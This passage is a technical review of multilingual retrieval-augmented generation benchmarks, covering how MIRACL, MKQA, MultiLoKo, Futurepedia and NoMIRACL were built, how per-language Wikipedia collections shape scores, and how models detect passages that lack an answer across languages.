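Zhang and colleagues ran daily automatic checks that flagged questions if they were empty, unusually long or short, very similar to an earlier one, or without a question word or question mark. A second group of native speakers reviewed samples by hand. They found spelling mistakes, grammar mistakes or artificial wording in about 12% of the questions, but almost none of these flaws made a question hard to understand. The researchers kept the flawed questions because real users make mistakes too.

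The reviewers also relabeled a sample of passages and agreed with the first annotator more than 80% of the time. Disagreements came from mistakes, more often the reviewer's, or from passages that were on topic but didn't quite answer the question. The 80% figure is raw agreement, which includes some agreement by chance, so small differences between two retrievers on MIRACL are not very reliable.

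In total, there are more than 726,000 labels for 78,000 questions, although the figures for the individual languages add up to 724,625 labels. The work took over 10,000 hours, or at least $185,000 in wages at the $18.50 an hour that Zhang and colleagues offered.

Zhang and colleagues discarded a question if none of its passages was relevant. Some of these questions didn't ask for a fact, such as a Finnish annotator's question about how young people can take part in Finnish society. Others were reasonable, but Wikipedia didn't have enough information to answer them. Yoruba Wikipedia, for example, does not give the size of a tennis court. In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) used the 24,825 discarded questions as one half of NoMIRACL, a test of whether models can detect that an answer is missing.

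Comparing the two datasets shows that this filter removed a much larger share of the questions in Yoruba than in Spanish. Annotators wrote all the questions in both languages from scratch by the same procedure, but about 11% of the Spanish questions and about 90% of the Yoruba ones ended up without a relevant passage. MIRACL's Yoruba questions are therefore the roughly 10% for which three retrievers could find an answer in Yoruba Wikipedia. A Yoruba speaker who asks whatever comes to mind will get much worse results than a score on those questions suggests.

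### Translating the questions instead

Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020), in *MKQA*, started with 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, which real users had asked in English. Professional translators, who had to live in the relevant region and pass an English exam, translated every question into 25 other languages and dialects. MKQA's English questions are more realistic than MIRACL's because they came from real users, whereas paid annotators wrote MIRACL's.

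Five annotators searched the web to answer each question, and an answer usually needed support from at least two of them. The researchers linked answers to Wikidata entries where they could. For example, the answer to "who produces the most pistachios in the world" is the entry for Iran, which lists the country's names in many languages. Because no answer depends on a particular passage, MKQA can be used to score any system, regardless of which documents it searches.

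MKQA has no passage labels, so it can't be used to score retrieval separately. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) gets around this by using only the 2,827 questions that also appear in a dataset with labeled documents. MKQA is still regularly used for RAG, including in Chirkova and colleagues' study.

Questions translated from English are about what English speakers want to know. Zhang, Ma and colleagues give the example of a question about who starred in the film about the bridge over the River Kwai, which few people would ask in Swahili. Longpre and colleagues estimated that differences in place or culture make fewer than 4% of their answers wrong, but they did not check whether people would ask the questions in other languages. Translation also cannot add questions that are missing from the English set. For example, one of TyDi QA's Bengali questions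 is what sapodilla tastes like, and English texts seldom mention that fruit.

Translation also affects wording. According to Clark and colleagues, translators tend to keep English word order even in languages that allow other orders, such as Czech, and to write more formally than people normally do. This makes the text more like English, which may favor models trained mostly on English.

Graders working for Longpre and colleagues checked about a hundred questions per language and accepted 99% of the German translations and 92% of the Chinese ones. In one German question, the translator rendered the "words to" a song literally as "Worte", which is not how a German would ask for lyrics. Even when a question is translated well, its English answer can be wrong for a German viewer. The show *Man v. Food*, for example, has eight seasons in English but five in its German version.

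### How much the choice changes the scores

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compares questions written by native speakers with translated ones. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions about local subjects, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden. Translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English. Eleven models from 2024 and early 2025 answered from memory, without being given any passages.

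Some models' scores in a language differed by up to 22 points between the local questions and those translated from English. Averaged over the models, the difference reached 15 points in one direction for some languages and 8 points in the other direction for others. The order of the languages by difficulty also differed between the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order. The score differences largely cancel out in an average over all languages, so a single multilingual score can hide them. The ranking of the models was the same on both sets.

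This comparison changes the subject matter along with the wording, but two others in the same study keep the subject matter fixed. In the first, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model tested, scored about 6 points higher on the local questions in their own language than in English. In the second, Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with ones from Google Translate, and every model lost between 2% and 34% of its score. Machine translation changed the apparent difficulty of some languages by up to 12 points, but again hardly affected the ranking of the models.

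The figures don't carry over directly to RAG. A model answering from memory is likely to get a question about a Swedish singer wrong if its training data didn't cover her, but in RAG a retrieved passage can supply the missing fact. Subject matter should therefore affect the answering stage less. The study provides no evidence about how it affects the search stage.

### The case for asking the same questions everywhere

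Native-speaker questions also have a serious weakness. Clark and colleagues say that scores on TyDi QA can't be compared across languages, because each language has different questions, different annotators and a different Wikipedia. Their results for picking the right passage in an article show how large the problem is. These results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

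| Language | Always picking the first passage | mBERT | One human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 64.7 | 81.7 | 85.4 |
| Telugu | 23.3 | 81.3 | 95.0 |
| Russian | 30.0 | 63.2 | 87.2 |
| Korean | 19.9 | 56.8 | 72.9 |
| Japanese | 19.4 | 40.6 | 65.1 |

A baseline that always picks the first passage scores higher in Arabic than mBERT does in Russian. mBERT scores about twice as high in Arabic as in Japanese, but the human annotator also did much worse in Japanese, so at least part of the gap comes from the questions or the labels rather than the model.

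Longpre and colleagues' main argument for translation is that it makes scores comparable across languages. They point out that the share of TyDi QA questions with a short answer in the article ranges from 22% in Korean to 69% in Arabic, which makes it hard to say why a system does better in one language than in another. MKQA's translated questions cover the same subjects in every language, so a lower score in Korean can't be due to harder subjects. Clark and colleagues accept less comparable scores because, in their view, uneven questions and uneven Wikipedias are part of the problem that a system has to solve, and a benchmark that removes them may hide that problem.

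### Futurepedia

Even with identical questions, a model may be able to answer more of them in English from its training alone, and so rely less on the passages. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Languages are Equal*, built Futurepedia to rule this out. They collected Wikipedia articles that existed in eight languages (English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic) and used GPT-4o to turn matching facts from Wikidata into questions and answers. They changed the dates to random years between 2124 and 2200. They then used GPT-4o to replace the people, films and other subjects of the questions with invented ones, and to translate the new names into all eight languages.

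Three experts per language checked and corrected the results, which left 197 documents with the same content in every language. The test prompt states that the year is 2200. A model can't have memorized the producer of a fictional miniseries, so it has to find the answer in the documents.

Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier and scored them with Chirkova and colleagues' count of three-letter sequences. When the question and document were in the same language, Qwen2-72B had the highest average over the eight languages, at 84.5, followed by GPT-4o at 82.9. GPT-3.5 scored about 73 in both English and Chinese but 32.7 in Arabic. The content is the same in all three languages, so harder Arabic questions can't explain this gap.

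The researchers' Arabic figures only partly support their conclusion that models do better in languages with more resources. Qwen2-7B scored 79.2 in Arabic and Aya-23-8B scored 72.3, both above those models' averages over all eight languages. GPT-3.5's sharp drop in Arabic looks more like a fault of that model than a general rule.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate the Arabic documents and questions into English. Qwen2-7B's score fell from 79.2 to 42.5, which they attribute to mistranslated names. Invented names have no established English spelling, so the loss would probably be smaller with real ones.

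All six models scored 8 to 25 points lower on average when the document was in a different language from the question. In a third test, the models received eight documents, each in a different language and with a different answer. They mostly chose the English answer, although GPT-4o sometimes chose the one in the question's language. These models are now old, but Lu and colleagues still found a loss across languages when they tested agents in 2026.

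Futurepedia covers only subjects with an article in all eight languages, which keeps the comparison fair but excludes most local subjects. GPT-4o wrote the questions from known answers, the practice that TyDi QA was designed to avoid, and was then one of the models tested. With 197 documents, a difference of two or three points between languages could easily be chance.

### Which questions for which comparison

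A company choosing a RAG system for Hindi speakers should compare the candidates on questions that Hindi speakers wrote. Every system gets the same questions, so the comparison is fair even if the Hindi questions are harder than the Arabic ones. The retrievers also have to handle the spelling and vocabulary that Hindi speakers use. Where no such questions exist, translated ones are a reasonable substitute for comparing language models, since Hupkes and Bogoychev's results suggest that they would often produce the same ranking. Translated questions are riskier for choosing a retriever, because the wording of a question directly affects what the retriever finds.

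A developer who wants to know whether a model reads Arabic as well as English needs the same content in both languages, as in MKQA or, if memory is a concern, Futurepedia. A low Arabic score may then reflect a problem with the model, its retriever or the translation, so human checking of the translations is especially important.

Neither translated nor native question datasets measure whether a RAG system serves Arabic speakers as well as English speakers. Translated datasets leave out questions that only Arabic speakers ask, and native questions differ in difficulty between languages by an unknown amount. MultiLoKo comes closest because it has local questions and human translations to and from English, but it has no passages for a RAG system to search.

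## What do per-language Wikipedia collections add, and what do they distort?

MIRACL and most other multilingual tests of RAG search Wikipedia, so its gaps influence much of what researchers know about the subject.

### How the collections are made

The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes a complete copy, called a dump, of each language edition of Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues took one dump per language and ran WikiExtractor, a program that strips out the formatting codes and leaves plain text. They split the text into passages at blank lines and numbered the passages within each article so that a system can reassemble the article. WikiExtractor normally discards tables and the fact boxes beside articles, so no retriever can find a town's population if it appears only in the fact box.

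Wikipedia is the obvious source for this kind of work because its licence lets anyone copy and republish the text, and it has editions in more than 300 languages. The editions all use the same format, so one program can process all eighteen of MIRACL's languages. The table shows the collection sizes that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Language | Year of copy | Passages | Articles | Passages per article |
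|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2019 | 32,893,221 | 5,758,285 | 5.7 |
| German | 2022 | 15,866,222 | 2,651,352 | 6.0 |
| French | 2022 | 14,636,953 | 2,325,608 | 6.3 |
| Spanish | 2022 | 10,373,953 | 1,669,181 | 6.2 |
| Russian | 2019 | 9,543,918 | 1,476,045 | 6.5 |
| Japanese | 2019 | 6,953,614 | 1,133,444 | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 2022 | 4,934,368 | 1,246,389 | 4.0 |
| Persian | 2022 | 2,207,172 | 857,827 | 2.6 |
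| Arabic | 2019 | 2,061,414 | 656,982 | 3.1 |
| Finnish | 2019 | 1,883,509 | 447,815 | 4.2 |
| Korean | 2019 | 1,486,752 | 437,373 | 3.4 |
| Indonesian | 2019 | 1,446,315 | 446,330 | 3.2 |
| Thai | 2019 | 542,166 | 128,179 | 4.2 |
| Telugu | 2019 | 518,079 | 66,353 | 7.8 |
| Hindi | 2022 | 506,264 | 148,107 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 2019 | 297,265 | 63,762 | 4.7 |
| Swahili | 2019 | 131,924 | 47,793 | 2.8 |
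| Yoruba | 2022 | 49,043 | 33,094 | 1.5 |

English has about 670 times as many passages as Yoruba. English passages are also longer, averaging 65 words compared with 28 in Yoruba, so the difference in total text is even larger. Articles average about 370 words in English and about 40 in Yoruba, so a typical Yoruba article is a sentence or two. Telugu also has a small Wikipedia, with only twice as many articles as Yoruba, but its articles average about 400 words, slightly more than the English ones.

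MIRACL's Wikipedia copies for the eleven languages inherited from TyDi QA date from early 2019, and the others date from March 2022. A question about the Covid-19 pandemic may therefore have an answer in the German collection but can't have one in the English collection. Both dates are earlier than the release of ChatGPT, so MIRACL doesn't include any text that chatbots have since added to small Wikipedias, but it may well include articles from older machine translation programs.

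The number of passages also depends on how researchers split the text. Chirkova and colleagues split Wikipedia into 27 million passages in Japanese and 25 million in English, with median lengths of 208 and 624 characters respectively. MIRACL splits it differently and has nearly five times as many passages in English as in Japanese. Passage counts are a rough guide to how much a Wikipedia contains and are only comparable within one benchmark.

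### What a local Wikipedia adds

The English Wikipedia is so much larger than the others that a developer might reasonably ask whether to include them. Chirkova and colleagues compared the two options on XOR-TyDi QA, a dataset of native speakers' questions with answers in either the local or the English Wikipedia. They used Command-R, a 2024 language model, and scored its replies with their count of three-letter sequences.

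On Finnish questions, the model scored 58.9 with passages from Finnish Wikipedia and 45.2 with passages from English Wikipedia, which had about seventeen times as many passages in the version used. The local Wikipedia also gave higher scores for Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Russian, by 5 to 13 points. But on MKQA, which uses questions originally asked by English speakers, English Wikipedia gave higher scores than the local one in all twelve other languages, by more than 10 points in Finnish.

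The local advantage comes partly from how XOR-TyDi QA was built. According to *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (2022), an overview of a competition that used both XOR-TyDi QA and MKQA, half of the questions in XOR-TyDi QA have answers from the Wikipedia of their own language. The question writers had also seen the opening of a local article before writing. Still, real Finnish speakers presumably ask about Finnish matters more often than the Americans whose questions are in MKQA, and a benchmark that searched only English Wikipedia would miss what Finnish sources can add.

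### Questions that a small Wikipedia cannot answer

NoMIRACL contains 3,814 Yoruba questions for which annotators found no relevant passage, while MIRACL has just 407 for which they found one. In English, most questions do have a relevant passage, with 2,589 that have one and 656 that don't. These counts give only an approximate share for English, because the 2,589 excludes 3,597 questions from MIRACL's training set and one of its two test sets. Including them would lower the unanswerable share from about 20% to about 10%. But 10% would be too low, because all the excluded questions came from TyDi QA through Mr. TyDi, which had already dropped the questions without an answer.

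Wikipedia may contain the answer to a question even when a dataset lists no relevant passage for it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined TyDi QA's unanswerable questions in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. In 50 to 74% of the cases examined, depending on the language, the annotator had been given the wrong document, and half of the answers found were on other Wikipedia pages. Some questions could be answered only by combining several paragraphs, which the paper puts at 32% in Russian and 20% in Korean, compared with 6% in the English dataset Natural Questions. Wikipedia also has real gaps. For example, Korean Wikipedia had no useful article for one question about Pokémon, which a fan site answered.

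This problem affected MIRACL's annotators less because their passages came from all of Wikipedia instead of one article. But they saw only about ten passages per question, so some of the 3,814 Yoruba questions probably do have an answer somewhere in the collection. Most probably don't, because the collection is small, with 49,043 passages of about 28 words each.

*XOR QA* (2020) makes use of gaps in per-language Wikipedias. It takes questions that TyDi QA's annotators could not answer and looks for the answers in English Wikipedia, so the questions really do require a search in another language. Its dataset, XOR-TyDi QA, covers Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. Cost and the availability of translators influenced the choice of languages, and Indonesian, Swahili and Thai were left out. Swahili has the smallest Wikipedia of all the languages in TyDi QA, so its speakers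 would have had the most to gain from a search in English.

All the baseline systems in the 2022 competition did worse on questions that required English Wikipedia than on questions with an answer in the local Wikipedia. Searching across languages is harder, but that may not be the only reason. *MIA 2022 Shared Task* points out that these are also the questions TyDi QA's annotators had failed to answer, so they may be harder in any language.

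### Fewer near misses

A small collection can also make a language look easier than it is. If someone asks how big a tennis court is, a search of English Wikipedia will return ten passages about tennis courts, perhaps on their surfaces, history or net height, and the model has to read closely to see whether any gives the dimensions. Yoruba Wikipedia has so few passages on tennis that most of the ten will be about players or other sports, which a model can reject without understanding much Yoruba. Anyone comparing NoMIRACL's hallucination rates (how often a model says that an answer is present when it is not) in Swahili or Yoruba with those in English should allow for this.

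The same thing may happen in search. A retriever that returns 100 passages is returning one in every 490 from the Yoruba collection but one in every 329,000 from the English one. Averaging the nDCG scores that Zhang and colleagues report for each language gives BM25, which matches words, 0.28 on the five largest collections and 0.45 on the five smallest. Word matching is unlikely to suit Yoruba, Swahili and Telugu so much better than German and French, so collection size is a likely cause, though differences in the questions may also contribute.

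The dense retriever mDPR, which was trained for retrieval on English data only, shows the opposite pattern, with an average score of 0.44 in the five largest collections and 0.38 in the five smallest. If small collections make retrieval easier for mDPR too, its real weakness in the low-resource languages is greater than the 0.06 gap suggests. One could check this by cutting English Wikipedia down to 49,043 passages, keeping those with labels, and measuring how much the English scores rise.

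### Answers from memory

Language models are trained on Wikipedia, so they can often answer questions about it without retrieved passages. As evidence, Liu and colleagues cite Chirkova and colleagues for the claim that Command-R can answer 47.5% of XOR-TyDi QA's questions without retrieval, but they misread the figure. It is the model's average score for matching three-letter sequences on the English questions from TyDi QA, not the share of questions it got right. In the other languages that Chirkova and colleagues tested on XOR-TyDi QA, the score without retrieval ranged from 21.0 in Japanese to 47.7 in Arabic.

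The English score rose from 47.5 without retrieval to 64.2 with passages from English Wikipedia, so the model could reach about three quarters of the higher score from memory. The Finnish score rose from 30.8 to 58.9 with passages from Finnish Wikipedia, so only about half came from memory. A useless retriever would lower the score less in English than in Finnish, because the model could more often answer from memory. A benchmark of this kind therefore understates the importance of search, by a different amount in each language.

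To keep models from answering from memory, Liu and colleagues based XRAG's questions on news published between June and November 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. GPT-4o answered only 6.3% of the questions correctly without the articles, and 62.4% with them when both questions and articles were in English. Models released in 2026 were presumably trained on 2024 news, so a developer who uses XRAG today should first measure how many questions the model can answer without the articles. Futurepedia's invented people and films should remain useful for longer, at least until the dataset itself ends up in training data.

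### Arabic and English government documents

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) argue that Wikipedia tests have hidden a serious weakness in retrieval. They describe their setting as corporate, although the documents come from two public United Arab Emirates government websites. The first has 390 laws in both Arabic and English. The second has travel information, such as visa rules and embassy contacts, with one document per country in each language.

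The researchers kept only one version of each document, choosing its language at random. A program then generated about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel from these documents, also in randomly chosen languages. All four combinations of question language and document language therefore occur about equally often, and each answer appears in only one language. This comparison is much cleaner than Wikipedia allows, because an Arabic law and its English version have the same content.

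A retriever picked twenty passages, a reranker cut these to five, and Qwen-2.5-14B wrote the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided whether each passage contained the answer and whether the final reply was correct. Native speakers agreed with its grading of replies, or found the case debatable, 95% of the time in English and 98% in Arabic. (For that check, the researchers used questions about Wikipedia, not about laws or visas.)

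The next table shows the results for the laws with two widely used multilingual retrievers. "Found" is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the twenty passages contained the answer.

| Question | Document | BGE-M3: found | BGE-M3: correct replies | Multilingual-E5: found | Multilingual-E5: correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92 | 67 | 88 | 67 |
| English | English | 86 | 68 | 88 | 70 |
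| Arabic | English | 89 | 68 | 51 | 38 |
| English | Arabic | 56 | 30 | 41 | 22 |

When the question and the law were in the same language, both retrievers did as well in Arabic as in English. They did worse when the languages differed, and worst when the question was in English and the law was in Arabic. Results on the travel documents were broadly similar, with smaller losses for BGE-M3.

When Amiraz and colleagues restricted each search to the language of the document that contained the answer, nearly all of the loss disappeared. The retrievers can therefore match an English question to Arabic text well enough to rank the right Arabic passage above other Arabic passages. They fail when Arabic and English passages are ranked in one list, because less useful English passages get higher scores than the right Arabic one.

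A real system can't know in advance which language holds the answer, so the researchers tried a simpler fix: taking the ten best passages in each language. The share of questions for which the search succeeded rose by 3 to 5 percentage points with BGE-M3 and by about 20 with Multilingual-E5, with no significant loss when the languages matched. Equal shares make sense for a collection that is half Arabic and half English, but it is much less clear how to divide the twenty passages among twelve languages, or when 95% of the documents are in one language.

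Amiraz and colleagues call retrieval the critical bottleneck. This fits Multilingual-E5, which failed to retrieve the answer to a third of the questions about laws. BGE-M3 failed on 18% of them, and the language model answered 21% incorrectly when it had received the right passage, so neither stage was clearly the bottleneck. Retrieval is clearly the main problem only when the question and the passage are in different languages.

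MIRACL would have missed this problem because each of its collections is in a single language, so passages in different languages never compete. Chirkova and colleagues searched Wikipedia in many languages at once, also with BGE-M3, and found that it worked reasonably well. But the same fact often appears in several Wikipedias, so a system that overlooks the Arabic passage may still find an English one. If it finds neither, the model may answer correctly from its training. Qwen got 27% of the questions about the laws right without any passages. Amiraz and colleagues' explanation is still the most plausible one, although their questions were machine-generated from the documents and the comparison is indirect because they didn't run their own test on Wikipedia.

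### How the text is extracted and prepared

Company documents are often PDFs or scans, and a program has to turn them into text before a text retriever can search them. If the program converts some languages badly, those languages will score lower however good the retriever is. Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval or Representation?*, measured this effect on VisR-Bench, a benchmark of questions about long documents with many tables and figures. The retriever succeeds if the page with the answer is among its top five results.

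They kept BM25 as the retriever and changed only the text it searched. They first replaced the benchmark's own text with the output of three other extraction programs, then added processing suited to each language, such as splitting Japanese, which has no spaces, into words or reducing Czech nouns to their dictionary forms. The average success rate over fifteen languages rose from 73.9% to 82.8%. That is higher than any dense text retriever in their comparison, all of which used the benchmark's original text, and close to the 84.4% of a leading retriever that works from page images.

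| Language | BM25 with the original text | BM25 with the best text and processing |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| Vietnamese | 73.2 | 83.7 |
| Finnish | 70.3 | 80.3 |
| Japanese | 39.4 | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 20.7 | 47.2 |
| Average of 15 languages | 73.9 | 82.8 |

Japanese began 43 points behind Spanish and finished level with it. The fault was in the text, though the first column alone would suggest that BM25 doesn't work in Japanese. Arabic and Japanese account for more than half of the total improvement, and the other thirteen languages gained about 5 points on average. Arabic remained far behind after the changes, but no other retriever in the comparison got above 36% in Arabic, so the Arabic documents may be harder.

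These gains are somewhat overstated, because Asenov and colleagues chose the best combination for each language using the same questions they used for the final score. The task also differs from searching Wikipedia, since the retriever looks for one page in a document, not one passage among millions.

Wikipedia is already digital text, so errors in reading scanned pages can't affect MIRACL, which makes it easier to compare retrievers. But results can still depend on how each language's text is processed. For BM25, Zhang and colleagues used the language-specific processing in Lucene, a standard search library, where it existed. For the other languages, probably including Yoruba, they split the text at spaces and left the words unchanged. Asenov and colleagues found that a single processing step could change the success rate by more than 10 points, so a few of MIRACL's differences between languages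 may reflect differences in Lucene's language support.

### Collections outside Wikipedia

Some researchers choose Wikipedia because its text is clean. In *MTRACE*, Bakkali and Mudet (2026) study how to search texts from different periods, in which the names of places and people change (Burma and Myanmar, for example). To avoid the many scanning errors in historical archives, they tested their system on French and English Wikipedia passages from MIRACL.

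Bakkali and Mudet test their system on MIRACL, whose passages are copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2019 or 2022. Most of the wording is modern, so the test contains little of the old vocabulary that the system is meant to handle, and they leave directly measuring changes in wording to future work. They wrote fifty questions themselves, half in French and half in English. One asks what caused the American Civil War, which almost any language model can answer without retrieval. When the system rephrased each question in five ways and merged the search results, it did no better than with a single search, but they judged this by how similar the passages were to the question, not by whether the passages were relevant.

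News collections such as those in NeuCLIR, RAGTIME and XRAG avoid some of Wikipedia's faults, but they mostly cover languages with a large press. CIRAL is an exception, with more than 2.5 million passages in Hausa, Somali, Swahili and Yoruba collected from African websites (Adeyemi et al., 2024). MIRACL has about 181,000 Wikipedia passages in Swahili and Yoruba together. Even allowing for CIRAL's two additional languages and for differences in how the researchers split the text, these languages evidently have far more text to search than their Wikipedias contain. Many of the questions that MIRACL's annotators discarded might have answers there. However, CIRAL's questions are in English, so it tests whether English speakers, rather than Yoruba speakers, can find Yoruba sources.

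## Do models know when the passages hold no answer, and does that depend on the language?

MIRACL's annotators found no relevant passage in Yoruba Wikipedia for about 90% of the questions they wrote in Yoruba. A RAG system that searches this collection will therefore often give its language model nothing useful, and the model should then respond that it has no answer. NoMIRACL tests whether models do this in each of MIRACL's eighteen languages.

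### How NoMIRACL works

Thakur and colleagues released the dataset in 2023 with results for GPT-4, then tested many more models for the 2024 revision. Each question comes with passages that an annotator has judged for relevance. The annotator found no relevant passages for questions in the non-relevant subset and at least one for each question in the relevant subset. The model must reply either that an answer is present or "I don't know", without having to give the answer. The researchers used up to 250 questions per language from each subset.

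They then calculated two rates:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

For questions with no relevant passage, FP (false positives) counts the model's replies that an answer was present, and TN (true negatives) counts its replies of "I don't know". For questions with a relevant passage, TP (true positives) counts the replies that an answer was present, and FN (false negatives) counts the replies of "I don't know".

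"Hallucination" has a narrower meaning here than usual. The model only reports whether the passages contain an answer, so it hallucinates when it reports one that isn't there. A true positive is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model can correctly report that the answer is present without being able to find it.

Zhang and colleagues concede that a discarded question may still have a relevant passage elsewhere in the collection, but this doesn't affect NoMIRACL, which tests models only on the passages in the prompt, all of which a person has read. The labels are still imperfect because a passage judged relevant may not contain the answer, as with the Hindi question about the leader of the Congress party. A model that replied "I don't know" to such a question would be right, but NoMIRACL would count the reply as an error, so even a perfect reader would probably not score zero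 on both rates.

*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, points out that most tests treat refusal as all or nothing, although models sometimes decline and then answer anyway. NoMIRACL has no category for such a reply.

### Results for models of 2023 and 2024

Meta's LLAMA-2 and Microsoft's Orca-2 replied that an answer was present almost regardless of what the passages contained, and their hallucination rates were above 88%. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, had a rate of 17.4%, but its error rate was above 40%. Other models in the Mistral and LLAMA-3 families also hallucinated less than LLAMA-2, but had error rates of up to 74.9%.

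Thakur and colleagues found the best balance in GPT-4, but it still wrongly reported an answer in 35.5% of the cases where there was none, according to the revised version of their paper. The 2023 version gives this hallucination rate as 33.2%, with an error rate of 14.9%.

Hallucination rates vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. GPT-3.5's rate ranged from 25.2% in Swahili to 95.2% in Bengali. GPT-4 hallucinated often in English and French, two of the languages with the most training data. Some models would seem more trustworthy in Swahili than in English if judged by this rate alone.

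### Mistral-7B in English and Swahili

The error rate changes that impression, as the results for Mistral-7B (version 0.3) show. The counts below assume the full 250 questions in each subset.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| No answer in the passages, but the model replied that there was one | 107 of 250 (42.8%) | 37 of 250 (14.8%) |
| Answer in the passages, but the model replied "I don't know" | 20 of 250 (8.0%) | 144 of 250 (57.6%) |
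| Average of the two rates | 25.4% | 36.2% |

The Swahili hallucination rate is about a third of the English one, and the 28-point gap is far too large to be chance with 250 questions. But in Swahili the model also missed more than half of the answers that were in the passages. The average of its hallucination and error rates is 10.8 points worse than in English. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an error rate of 100%, for an average of 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

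These figures combine two things: how well the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, and how readily it replies that an answer is present. It gave that reply to 67% of all the English questions and 29% of the Swahili ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, has a measure for the first of these:

$$d' = z(1 - \text{error rate}) - z(\text{hallucination rate})$$

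Here $z$ converts a proportion into a point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. If a model claims an answer equally often in both subsets, $d'$ is zero. Mistral-7B's $d'$ is 1.59 in English and 0.85 in Swahili. The measure depends on an assumption about normal curves that can't be tested with two numbers per language, but the gap is large. In Swahili the model was more cautious and much worse at telling whether the passages held an answer.

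Caution can still be useful when most questions have no answer in the passages. The average gives both kinds of error equal weight, as if half of all questions had no answer. If more than about 64% had none, Mistral-7B's Swahili error rates would produce fewer wrong replies than its English ones. At 90%, the share among MIRACL's original Yoruba questions, the Swahili rates would make 19% of replies wrong and the English rates 39%. But a program that always replied "I don't know" would be wrong only 10% of the time at that share, so a low error rate alone doesn't make a program useful.

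### Changing the prompt or training the model

Thakur and colleagues tried three variants of the prompt and, separately, fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples of the task). These changes generally either reduced one error while increasing the other or made both worse. One would expect a trade-off between the errors if a new prompt mostly changes how readily the model claims an answer and does little to improve how well it reads the passages.

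Later research on English models ran into something similar. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models given only irrelevant documents refused questions they could have answered from memory. Fine-tuning reduced these refusals, but better refusal behavior did not necessarily bring higher accuracy. (On NoMIRACL, the same refusals would count as correct, because the only question there is whether the passages contain an answer.)

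### Small collections or poor reading?

Thakur and colleagues suggest that the low hallucination rates in Swahili and Yoruba may be due to their small Wikipedias, which produce fewer near misses. This is a plausible explanation for the hallucination rates, but it doesn't explain why Mistral-7B missed 144 of 250 answers in Swahili. If the irrelevant passages are easy to dismiss, the relevant one should stand out more, so the error rate should be no higher than in English. GPT-3.5's results also fit the explanation poorly, since its hallucination rate was 95.2% in Bengali, which has the third-smallest collection in MIRACL, after Yoruba and Swahili.

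A competing explanation is that the model may read Swahili too poorly to find the answer even when the passages contain it, so it replies "I don't know" whether or not there is one. This would explain both of Mistral-7B's Swahili figures. It also agrees with *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), which attributes much of the gap between languages on reasoning problems to failures to understand the input.

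Bengali also doesn't fit the simple form of this explanation well. If GPT-3.5 read Bengali poorly, it responded by claiming almost every time that the passages held an answer. Perhaps a model that can't follow the passages falls back on a default reply, which is "I don't know" for some models and languages and "yes" for others. That would explain all the cases, but it would also explain almost any other result, so it needs a proper test.

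One such test would take English questions and their judged passages, have professional translators translate them into Swahili, and run the same model on both versions. The near misses would then be equally near in both languages. If collection size were the whole explanation, the error rate would be about the same in both languages, and so would the hallucination rate. If poor reading were the cause, the Swahili error rate would stay high.

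The other half of the experiment would stay in English but shrink the collection to the size of the Swahili one, and retrieve and judge new passages for the unanswerable questions. If the hallucination rate then fell clearly, that would show that collection size matters. Both explanations may well be partly right.

Another, easier check is to machine-translate NoMIRACL's Swahili questions and passages into English and run Mistral-7B again. If its error rate fell from 57.6% to near 8%, poor reading of Swahili would be the likely cause of the original errors. If the rate stayed high, the questions, the labels or the translation might be at fault.

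### The same problems in English, French and Greek

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) comes close to the first of these tests, using mathematics problems. It includes 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which were made for the English original by removing or contradicting a necessary piece of information. Claude Sonnet 5 translated them into French and Greek, and people checked the translations. The content is therefore the same in each language, and there is no collection to search.

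The researchers used two prompts. One asked the model to solve the problem step by step, and the other also allowed it to answer that the problem was unsolvable. Most models rarely gave that answer with the first prompt. With the second, Gemma 4 and two Qwen3 models identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly called more solvable problems unsolvable in French and Greek than in English. Collection size can't have caused these extra errors, so something about the language must have.

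Mistral-7B's extra refusals in Swahili came with fewer false claims that the passages held an answer, but the extra refusals here did not. The older Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost no Greek in its training, was markedly better at declining to answer in English than in French or Greek, so models are not reliably more cautious in languages they handle poorly.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama, one adapted to Greek and the other to French. In its own language, each adapted model recognized more unsolvable problems but also wrongly rejected more solvable ones. This looks like the trade-off that NoMIRACL's prompts and fine-tuning produced.

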